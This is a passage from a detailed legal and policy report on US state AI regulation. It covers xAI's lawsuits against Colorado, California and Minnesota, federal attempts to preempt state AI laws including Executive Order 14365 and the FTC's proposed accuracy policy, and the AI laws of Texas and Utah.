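The docket supports the second reading. Chung's order is entry 24, and entry 25, dated October 2, concerns a lawyer's withdrawal, so xAI filed nothing in June. The docket shows no sign that Weiser complained or that the court treated xAI as late. Everyone involved seems to have been waiting for the rules.

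Weiser adopted those rules on November 19, so the deadline is December 17. As of November 16, the date of the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's latest docket, xAI had not requested an injunction or amended its complaint. As of early December, no court has ruled on the constitutionality of either Colorado law. If xAI never files, no ruling will end the ban, and the state will probably have to ask the court to lift it.

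### California's training-data law

xAI has already asked for preliminary injunctions against two other state AI laws, and lost both times. Courts normally consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, how the harms on each side compare, and what serves the public interest.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its size and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI an injunction on March 4, 2026 (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

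Bernal accepted that xAI had standing, because California had not ruled out enforcement. But he found that the company had not shown it was likely to win:

- **Trade secrets:** xAI argued that the state was taking its property without compensation. It had described the industry in general terms without showing that its own datasets were secret or distinctive.
- **Speech:** Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products. He applied *Central Hudson*, not strict scrutiny.
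- **Vagueness:** xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset", but had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. Bernal found the record too thin to decide for the company.

Bernal left open whether the law was constitutional. In a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim, because evidence might show that the disclosures were of little use to consumers or that the law required more than necessary.

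His reasoning on speech would help Colorado, where developers provide information to the businesses that use their products. The trade-secret ruling matters less, because Colorado lets developers withhold trade secrets and xAI made no trade-secret claim there.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which was still receiving briefs over the summer. A brief filed on July 22 in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) asks the court to apply *Zauderer*, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, also argues for relaxed review of accurate information about commercial products. A ruling for California on that basis would make xAI's disclosure claim in Colorado harder to win, although Colorado belongs to the Tenth Circuit and its judges would not have to follow it.

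### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law bans AI technology that makes realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people, and allows penalties of $500,000 per violation. Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban restricted speech based on its content and was too broad.

Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on July 31. Frank (2026) wrote in *Order* that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". On September 4 he also refused a preliminary injunction, for similar reasons. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State".

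Frank did not consider whether xAI was likely to win on free speech grounds, according to AI Challenge Watch's litigation tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling therefore does not resolve the criticism in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that the law was not narrowly tailored. xAI appealed to the Eighth Circuit the same day. Minnesota can enforce the ban during the appeal.

The Minnesota decision is unlikely to hurt xAI much in Colorado. xAI sued Colorado almost three months before the 2024 Act was due to take effect, and Chung's order set the timetable for its next motion, so the state would struggle to argue that the company waited too long. Colorado would also find it harder than Minnesota to show that the balance of harms strongly favors the state, because the benefits of a notice or an explanation are less obvious than those of stopping fake sexual images. The Colorado ruling is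 therefore more likely to depend on the strength of xAI's constitutional claims.

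## Federal efforts to override state AI laws

The Justice Department argued that Colorado's 2024 Act violated the Equal Protection Clause. It did not argue that federal AI law displaced the Act, and it would have had little to cite because no general federal AI statute was in force. Since 2025, President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to fill that gap through legislation, an executive order and the powers of federal agencies.

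### What can displace a state law

Congress can override state law by writing a preemption clause into a statute. The clause in the federal cigarette labeling law, for example, bars states from imposing most health-based rules on cigarette advertising. If a statute has no such clause, a court may still find that it implicitly overrides state law, usually because nobody could obey both laws at once (*impossibility preemption*) or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve (*obstacle preemption*).

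A federal agency's rule can also displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) once tried to control how states accounted for telephone equipment when they set local rates. The Supreme Court ruled against it in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), writing that without authority from Congress an agency "literally has no power to act".

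Courts can block a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, which is what xAI wants in Colorado.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It cannot repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. President George W. Bush tried something similar in a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican citizens, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that Texas did not have to comply, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president that power.

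### The moratorium that Congress rejected

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The ban covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, so it would have blocked Colorado's 2024 Act and probably the 2026 law. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

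Opponents included seventeen Republican governors, who wrote to congressional leaders four days before the vote, according to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). Supporters tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defense bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress about the new attempt, and Republicans dropped the measure in early December.

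Congress could preempt state AI laws, but the moratorium failed for lack of votes. The administration then turned to measures that did not need a vote in Congress.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It gave federal officials several tasks:

- **Litigation:** The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Review of state laws:** The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state AI laws it considered onerous.
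- **Funding:** Commerce was to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- **FCC:** The commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- **Federal Trade Commission (FTC):** The commission had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs".
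- **Legislation:** White House advisers were to recommend a national framework to Congress.

The task force depends on the courts to override state AI laws. The Justice Department's most prominent challenge to such a law is its intervention in xAI's Colorado case, which had not led to a ruling on either Colorado law by early December 2026.

Commerce's list cannot suspend a state law, so its effect depends on the threat to withhold broadband grants. Congress may attach conditions to federal grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But Congress had written that condition itself, and a state could argue that Commerce has no authority to create one for a broadband program. The threat may still deter states before any court considers it, because a legislature short of money may not want to risk a grant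 over an AI bill.

The FCC would have to overcome the 1986 ruling. Congress gave the agency authority over communications by wire and radio, and a program that scores tenants is not obviously a form of either.

States kept legislating after the order, including Utah, where the White House had pressed lawmakers over a bill. ABC News reported in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against. Brennen's midyear count of new laws was only slightly lower than in 2025.

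The pressure may have more effect on which subjects legislators choose. Tyler Thompson, a Denver technology lawyer, said in Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that he expected states to focus on issues with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes, children's safety, companion chatbots and data centers. His list does not include anti-discrimination duties like those in the 2024 Act.

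### The White House framework and the bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House (2026) published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the recommendations to Congress that the order had called for. No state or company has to follow the framework unless Congress turns it into law.

The most detailed draft bill came from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan on June 4. It is called the Great American AI Act and runs to 269 pages, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). For three years, it would bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and the leading AI companies would face audits twice a year.

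This ban is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Most of the duties in Colorado's 2026 law would probably survive, because they apply to the employers, landlords and lenders that use software. It is less clear whether the ban would cover developers' duty to document their products. That duty applies to the companies that build the software, but only because someone sells or configures it for decisions about people. California's SB 53 is a more obvious target, since it deals with how companies manage the risks of their largest models.

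House Democratic critics rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan had offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption, but many of the people who wanted such rules evidently thought preemption was too much to concede.

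Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but did not expect quick action. By early December, Congress had enacted no law preempting state AI rules. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

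### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the March deadline in Trump's order, both sitting FTC commissioners voted to seek comments on the agency's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The FTC argues that AI companies have promised their customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and pursue the user's own goals. A company that secretly steers a model toward some other goal breaks that promise and may deceive its customers. In one of the FTC's examples, a company trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices".

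Under this argument, the company's motive doesn't matter, so a company that changed its model to comply with a state law could be as liable as one that did so to please its employees. The FTC adds that a state law requiring such deception would conflict with Section 5.

Ordinary "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical shortcomings, do not count as deception in themselves, although a company could still deceive people about how often they occur. A company can also protect itself by disclosing what its model aims to do, but the disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what customers expect. A line buried in the terms of service might not be enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

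Colorado is the FTC's main example. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) claimed that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological aims. The legislature had repealed the 2024 Act seven weeks earlier. In the proposal itself, the FTC acknowledges the change, but according to the law firm Spencer Fane, it thinks the revised act exposes AI companies to liability just as the original did. The provision at issue is section 6-1-1707 of the 2026 law, which concerns liability for discrimination, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog from the law firm Covington.

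### The theory and the text of Colorado's 2026 law

The law firm Reed Smith quotes the FTC as saying that Colorado's act makes AI companies liable for "discriminatory outcomes caused by their customers' use of their products". That is true but incomplete, because the liability comes from older discrimination law and applies to a developer only for uses the developer intended or promoted. Section 6-1-1707 does not require a developer to change a model's output. The 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care, which the legislature has repealed, came closer to requiring this.

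Fear of liability could still lead a developer to change its product. Suppose the company behind the tenant score with the 60-to-36 gap in approvals stops counting eviction cases that judges dismissed. If those cases didn't help predict missed rent, the score is at least as accurate as before. If they did, the score is now slightly less accurate than the company may have advertised. The company could solve that problem by explaining the change to landlords in the documentation that Colorado already requires it to give them.

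It might instead secretly add points to every Black applicant's score. This is much closer to what the FTC describes, because the landlord would be buying a product that works differently from its description. But Colorado's law does not require this, and housing law already forbids treating applicants differently because of race.

The FTC's reasoning would also be hard to limit to Colorado. Federal employment law makes employers liable for disparate impact, so a company that sells hiring software may adjust it to help customers comply. If an undisclosed adjustment is deceptive when made for fear of a discrimination suit under Colorado law, it should also be deceptive when made for fear of a federal suit.

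### Objections to the FTC's account of accuracy

Several critics reject the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* makes this argument on behalf of low-income consumers, and the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) makes it in a letter that 20 other attorneys general joined, including Colorado's Phil Weiser. One example in the letter is a genetic risk tool that works less well for patients who aren't white, because most of its data came from white people. Correcting that bias would make the tool more accurate.

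The attorneys general also point out that AI companies already alter their models' output for other reasons, such as to avoid helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and few customers would feel deceived by that.

These examples don't rule out a conflict between bias and accuracy, because a trait can be a genuine statistical predictor and still have an effect that discrimination law does not allow. But beyond a possible conflict, the FTC has to show that the customer expected something else and that the difference mattered.

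EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. It cites a July 2026 poll for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll is weak evidence of what consumers expect, because people can want a rule without believing that products already follow it. EPIC's legal argument is better, because a landlord who buys screening software presumably expects to be able to use it legally, and would have more reason to feel deceived if the seller had ignored discrimination law.

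Other objections concern the FTC's power over speech. The libertarian Cato Institute warned that the commission would become an "arbiter of truth", making subjective judgments about which answers were ideological. It compared the proposal to a warning the FTC sent Apple News in February 2026 about its choice of stories. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital-rights groups that often want more regulation of technology companies than Cato does, also objected on free-speech grounds. The FTC could answer that it would be policing misleading advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect.

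The FTC has a reasonable point that a company should not advertise a model as neutral while secretly training it to favor one political side. Moriarty, a former adviser to the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, thinks the theory could support much wider regulation. For example, users may also expect a chatbot to recommend the best product for them, not one whose maker has paid. A later FTC could use the same reasoning against undisclosed advertising, so a statement meant to reduce regulation of AI companies may increase it.

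### Why a policy statement cannot preempt Colorado's law

The FTC concedes that its statute does not expressly preempt state law. It therefore relies on implied preemption, which it says applies only where a state law conflicts with "a federal regulatory scheme". This wording does not commit the FTC to saying that any particular law conflicts with Section 5. The commission did not reply when Stateline asked whether officials thought any state or city law currently did.

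Impossibility preemption does not apply, because a company can obey both federal and state law by disclosing what it has done, so the remaining theory is obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might argue that state laws could push developers into changes that are hard to explain fully to customers, which would make undisclosed distortion more common. That argument is possible, but it needs evidence that Colorado's law has this effect, and the law has not yet begun to apply.

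According to Moriarty, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general and argued against federal preemption.

A policy statement explains how an agency intends to enforce the law, but it does not bind courts or states. The FTC could sue a company under its theory, and the company might then argue that Section 5 overrides Colorado's law, but a judge would have to decide. Until then, a company that ignored Colorado's notice requirements because of the FTC's statement would be taking a considerable risk. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who commented on the proposal, told Stateline that its real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

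The comment period ended on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, and the FTC appears not to have adopted a final version since.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but none on state law.

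No voluntary agreement between companies and the president can displace a state statute. Such an agreement could still help companies politically if they use it to persuade legislators that binding rules are unnecessary. EPIC counters that seven large AI companies made voluntary commitments in 2023 and did not keep them.

### The argument over one national rule

The White House's case for a national rule is largely about cost. Executive Order 14365 criticizes a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which Trump argues is hardest on startups because they cannot afford a large legal staff. The order also criticizes some states for regulating conduct beyond their borders, and presents light national rules as a way to preserve the country's lead in AI. CCIA and Governor Polis have also favored a single national policy.

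The cost argument has some merit. A small company that sells tenant-screening software in 30 states may have to track 30 sets of definitions, even if its product is the same everywhere. A large competitor can spread that expense over many more customers.

Congress could spare companies this trouble by replacing state rules with national ones, or by removing state rules without replacing them. The 2025 moratorium would have done the second, so a rejected renter in Denver would have lost her right to an explanation without getting a federal one. The Obernolte–Trahan draft contains federal duties, but they concern catastrophic risks and would not help her either.

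The attorneys general argue that states should act partly because Congress has not. They call states "laboratories of democracy", whose laws can become models for other states and eventually for Congress. They also say that state consumer-protection and discrimination laws have long applied to new technologies, including software, without making it impossible to obey federal law.

EPIC adds that the patchwork is less burdensome than companies claim. It says that more than 80% of the AI bills introduced in the states do not pass, and that most deal with a single use of AI. It also notes that most of the country's AI companies are in California, even though the state is among those with the most AI laws.

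The California example is not very persuasive, because many of those companies were there before the laws and have reasons to stay, such as investors and skilled workers. It is also weak evidence about a small software firm in another state. The point about narrow bills is stronger, since a company that does not make chatbots can ignore most chatbot laws. Still, a company with several products may find many narrow laws harder to follow than a few broad ones.

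Congress could reduce the differences among state laws by setting a national minimum that states may exceed, as it did for medical privacy. A similar AI law could require every landlord to explain an automated refusal and still let Colorado require human review. That would help renters in states with no such law, but companies would still have to check each state for extra duties, which is the expense they want Congress to remove.

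## Narrow prohibitions and disclosure duties in Texas and Utah

Texas and Utah both have AI laws that apply to private companies, but neither requires them to look for discrimination or manage the risk of it. Texas mainly bans building or using AI for certain harmful purposes, although its legislators started with a bill much closer to Colorado's 2024 Act. Utah requires some businesses to tell people when they are talking to a machine.

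### How the Texas bill shrank

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, introduced House Bill 1709 just before Christmas 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Like Colorado's law, it covered high-risk systems that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The bill would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to complete an impact assessment every year.

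Parts of the bill were stricter than Colorado's law. Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* listed 13 kinds of decision, including parole, utilities and transportation, while Colorado's law listed eight. The bill would also have imposed duties on distributors and required developers to immediately correct any system they had reason to believe broke the rules, by recalling it if necessary.

Other parts of the bill were weaker. It exempted every firm that the US Small Business Administration counts as small, which in some industries includes companies with hundreds of employees. Software counted as a substantial factor only if it weighed more heavily than any other factor in the decision. A landlord who gave income 40% of the weight and a screening score 30% would have had no duties under the bill.

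The Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* argued that the bill would discourage investment. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* attributes the bill's replacement to the change of president, saying that technology companies allied with the new Trump administration pushed back in February 2025 and Capriglione's fellow Republicans followed. Capriglione filed a much shorter bill, HB 149, on March 14. The timing fits that account, but the original bill had other problems, since Colorado's governor, attorney general and main sponsor had already promised to rewrite the law it resembled.

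| Subject | HB 1709 as filed | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | Ban on intentional discrimination |
| Risk policy and yearly impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Explanation and appeal | For decisions that harmed health, safety or basic rights | Not required |
| Manipulation | Ban covered harmful aims and harmful effects | Ban covers only intentional encouragement of self-harm, violence or crime |
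| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government bodies |
| Unlawful sexual images | Ban on systems "capable of producing" them | Ban on systems made or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing them |
| Small firms | Exempt | Covered |
| Cure period | 30 days | 60 days |
| Lowest penalty tier | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |

The House passed the shorter bill 146 to 3 and the Senate passed it 31 to 0. The House then accepted the Senate's amendments 121 to 17. Capriglione told IAPP that Colorado regulated high-risk uses of AI, while Texas aimed to prevent and respond to harm from misuse.

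Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, 2025, nine days before the US Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws. In a statement filed with the signed copy of *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he wrote that if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell state agencies to make sure Texas lost no federal funding.

### What HB 149 bans

The act has applied since January 1, 2026, to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* forbids them to:

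- develop or deploy AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime;
- develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group;
- develop or deploy AI with the sole intent of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution;
- develop or distribute AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes;
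- intentionally develop or distribute a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child.

The word "sole" makes two of these bans very narrow. If a company sells an image generator to designers and knows that some customers use it to make fake nudes of their classmates, the ban probably does not apply, because the company also has a legitimate purpose. HB 1709 had the opposite problem. It was too broad, because almost any image generator might be "capable of producing" an illegal picture.

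Insurers are exempt from the discrimination ban when they provide insurance, as long as the state's insurance rules on unfair practices cover them. A federally insured bank complies with the ban if it follows banking law.

HB 149 also amended the Texas law that requires consent before a company captures someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face geometry for commercial use. Under the amendment, a picture on the internet does not by itself count as consent unless the person in it made it public. But the amendment also lets companies train AI on biometric data without consent, provided nobody uses the system to identify a particular individual.

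### Duties on government bodies

Texas is stricter with its own agencies. An agency that offers the public a chatbot must tell people that it is AI, even if that is obvious. It can do so through a link to a separate web page. Health-care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment. That duty appears to cover private doctors, but the legislature put it in a section about government agencies, so its scope is debatable.

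Government bodies may not give people a "social score" based on their behavior or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated harm. For example, a city could not use residents' social media posts to decide who gets a library card. Government bodies also may not use AI to identify people from biometric data or scraped images without consent if gathering the material would violate their legal rights. Public universities and hospital districts are exempt from both bans.

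State agencies also have to list their AI systems in regular technology reviews, but they may skip any duty in the act that the legislature has not funded. The Department of Information Resources, which runs much of the state's technology, has published a standard AI notice for agencies to use, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*.

HB 149 overrides local rules on the use of AI. Austin, for example, would need the legislature's permission to require landlords to disclose their screening software.

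### The intent standard

Under HB 149, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show an intent to discriminate. If a Dallas landlord's screening program had the 60-to-36 gap in approvals between white and Black applicants, the attorney general could use the gap as evidence of intent but would need other evidence as well.

Courts have long faced this question under the Constitution. The US Supreme Court said in *Arlington Heights* (1977), a zoning case, that judges may look at the events leading up to a decision and any departure from normal procedure. An email showing that the landlord chose a cutoff score after learning how many Black applicants it would exclude would be strong evidence. Knowing about the gap may not be enough, because the Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that a government must have acted "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in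 spite of" it. If Texas judges read HB 149 the same way, a landlord could see the gap and keep the program because it was cheap without violating the act.

Texas's discrimination ban does not apply to inadvertent bias. Critics of an intent standard object that most bias in software is unintended, so the law misses the most likely kind of harm. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* supports them, citing testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias or make wrong decisions about consumers.

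Civil-rights law still covers unintended bias. HB 149's rule on disparate impact applies only to its own discrimination ban, so disparate impact claims remain available in housing and employment. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on such claims in housing came from a case against Texas's own housing department. The rejected tenant in Dallas can sue the landlord under the Fair Housing Act without proving intent to discriminate.

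In practice, she would first have to suspect that software was involved and then obtain the approval figures. HB 149 doesn't require a private landlord to mention the program, give reasons for a refusal or calculate approval rates. She may also get less federal help than before, because President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Colorado's 2026 law doesn't require testing either, but it would at least require that she be told a score had played a part.

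An intent standard is cheap for honest companies to follow, and it gives them no reason to adjust scores by race. The Justice Department feared that Colorado's 2024 Act would give companies a reason to do so.

Intentional discrimination in housing, lending and employment was already illegal, so the ban changes less than it seems to. It does give the attorney general a set of penalties, and it applies directly to developers, who might otherwise argue that they are not the tenant's landlord or the applicant's employer.

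### Penalties and the cure period

Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the act's AI provisions, and only after giving the company 60 days' written notice. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and makes any necessary changes to its policies, the state cannot sue. Colorado also has a cure period, but its attorney general can skip it for knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030. The Texas cure period has no expiration date and no such exception, so even a company that deliberately built a chatbot to encourage suicide would get 60 days' notice.

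The penalties for companies that do not cure are:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable, or a broken promise to the attorney general about a cure | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

The daily penalty matters most for a company that ignores a notice. Thirty days of a continuing violation would cost between $60,000 and $1.2 million. Under the act, judges decide which violations are uncurable. A state licensing agency can also suspend or revoke a violator's license and impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further action.

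Companies have several defenses. A developer is not liable because someone else used its system in a prohibited way. A company is also not liable if it discovers the violation itself through user feedback or testing. Discovery through internal review counts too, but only if the company substantially follows a recognized risk framework. The act also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care. The clause is evidently left over from HB 1709.

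### Texas's enforcement record

HB 149 required an online way for people to submit complaints by September 2026, and the Texas Attorney General accepts complaints about AI through the office's privacy form. But the act appears to have led to no lawsuits in its first 11 months.

Attorney General Ken Paxton has used older laws instead. In August 2025, before HB 149 took effect, he opened an investigation into two developers whose chatbots allegedly posed as mental-health professionals, according to the law firm Hudson Cook. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes suits filed within days of each other in May against Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

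On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit relies on the deceptive trade practices law and a law on children's online safety, as Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) reports. One allegation is that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". HB 149 bans AI that encourages self-harm, but to sue under that ban, Paxton would have had to wait 60 days and show that OpenAI intended the result. Under the older deceptive trade practices law, he can argue that the company misdescribed its product.

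The older laws may also lead to much tougher remedies. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton wants a court to block minors from ChatGPT and to make OpenAI get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. HB 149 and the two Colorado laws would not require anything like that.

Klibanoff also points out that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, and that Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes made with Musk's chatbot, Grok. This illustrates the risk of giving one elected official sole power to enforce a law, as HB 149 does, though it does not make the claims against OpenAI wrong.

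Texas has elected a new attorney general and a new governor who promised more regulation of industry, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. The new attorney general may look harder for cases under HB 149 but will still have to prove intent.

### The Texas sandbox

HB 149 created a *regulatory sandbox* for AI, which lets a company test a system for a limited time while Texas suspends some of its rules. A company might, for example, ask to test a diagnostic program without a license that the state would otherwise require. Applicants must describe the system, assess its likely effects on consumers, explain how they would limit any harm, and get approval from the Department of Information Resources and the agency that regulates their business.

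A sandbox test can last up to 36 months, or longer with good cause. The state cannot punish the company for breaking waived rules during the test. The company must report quarterly on the system's performance, its risks and user feedback. HB 149's own bans still apply, so the sandbox offers relief mainly from other laws.

No private company appears to have used the sandbox yet. The six state agencies that GovTech reports are in an "AI sandbox" belong to a separate program for the public sector. The department must set up the private-sector sandbox in consultation with a new seven-member Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, but Tony Sauerhoff, the state's chief information officer, said in summer 2026 that appointments to the council were still pending. Once it has members, the council can study AI and advise legislators but cannot adopt binding rules, a power that HB 1709 would have given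 it.

### Utah's disclosure law

Utah Governor Spencer Cox signed Senate Bill 149 on March 13, 2024, two months before Colorado's governor signed the 2024 Act. The Utah law took effect that May (National Law Review, *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US*, 2024).

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) bars businesses from defending themselves against consumer-protection claims by blaming generative AI. If a store's chatbot gives false information about a warranty, the store is as responsible as if a salesperson had given it. The law also required businesses covered by the state's consumer-protection laws to disclose that a customer was dealing with AI if the customer asked. People in licensed occupations had to disclose this at the start of any AI conversation that formed part of their services.

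A year later, legislators narrowed both rules. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), known as SB 226, requires a business to answer a customer who asks whether they are talking to a human or AI only if the question is "clear and unambiguous." Licensed professionals now have to volunteer that they are using AI only in "high-risk" interactions, which involve either sensitive data (such as health or financial records) or personal advice that someone might rely on for a significant decision. A nurse's chatbot that asks about symptoms still has to identify itself, but a licensed hairstylist's chatbot that suggests a haircut probably doesn't unless the client asks.

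SB 226 also protects a business from enforcement of the disclosure rules if its chatbot clearly identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation. For many companies, a permanent label on the chat window will be simpler than deciding which conversations are high-risk.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the disclosure rules. It can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and a business that disobeys a resulting order can owe up to $5,000 for each breach. The state appears not to have announced any fines under these rules.

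Utah's disclosure rules cover only software designed to simulate human conversation. A Utah landlord who rejects a renter because of a screening score owes her no disclosure under this law, because she never talked to the program. If she chats with the landlord's leasing chatbot, the law lets her find out that it is AI, but not how the landlord will use her answers.

### The expiry date and the mental-health law

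Utah's original AI Policy Act was due to expire in May 2025. An update to BABL AI's *Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lists SB 226 and SB 332 among the laws that narrowed the act and extended it to July 1, 2027. Under the text of SB 226, the 2027 date applies to the chapter of the state code that contains the AI Policy Act, while the new disclosure rules are in a different chapter. The disclosure rules therefore appear likely to continue even if legislators let the AI Policy Act's chapter expire.

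House Bill 452, also from 2025, added duties for companies that offer mental-health chatbots. They must tell users that they are not talking to a human, and generally may not sell users' health information or use what they type to target advertising. A company can defend itself against some claims if it has filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The law is stricter than SB 226 because it requires companies to identify the chatbot without being asked and limits what they can do with the conversation.

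### Temporary relief from Utah's rules

The 2024 law also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, with a "learning laboratory" where the state studies a use of AI before deciding how to regulate it. The laboratory studied mental-health chatbots early on, and that work contributed to HB 452.

Utah's office can negotiate a temporary agreement with a company that wants to test a product. The agreement might reduce the company's fines or give it time to fix a problem before the state imposes a penalty, in exchange for limits on the test and safeguards for users. The office can fit the terms to each product, while Texas's sandbox mainly suspends license requirements and other rules.

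One of Utah's early agreements under this power covered ElizaChat, a mental-health app for teenagers. In January 2026 the state announced another, with Doctronic, to test software that renews some routine prescriptions, a task that normally requires a licensed clinician. These pilots could give legislators better evidence than they usually have, but only if the state publishes the failures as well as the successes. A company that wants its agreement extended has an interest in good results.

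### The bill the White House opposed

In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google employee, proposed a different kind of duty in HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish plans for safety and for protecting children, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. It also covered serious safety incidents and whistleblowers. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended the bill as a modest measure that created no new agency and no private right of action. The bill capped penalties at $1 million, and a committee approved it unanimously, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

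On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah legislators a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo had no legal force, cited no law, and named no clause that Fiefia could have changed to satisfy the White House.

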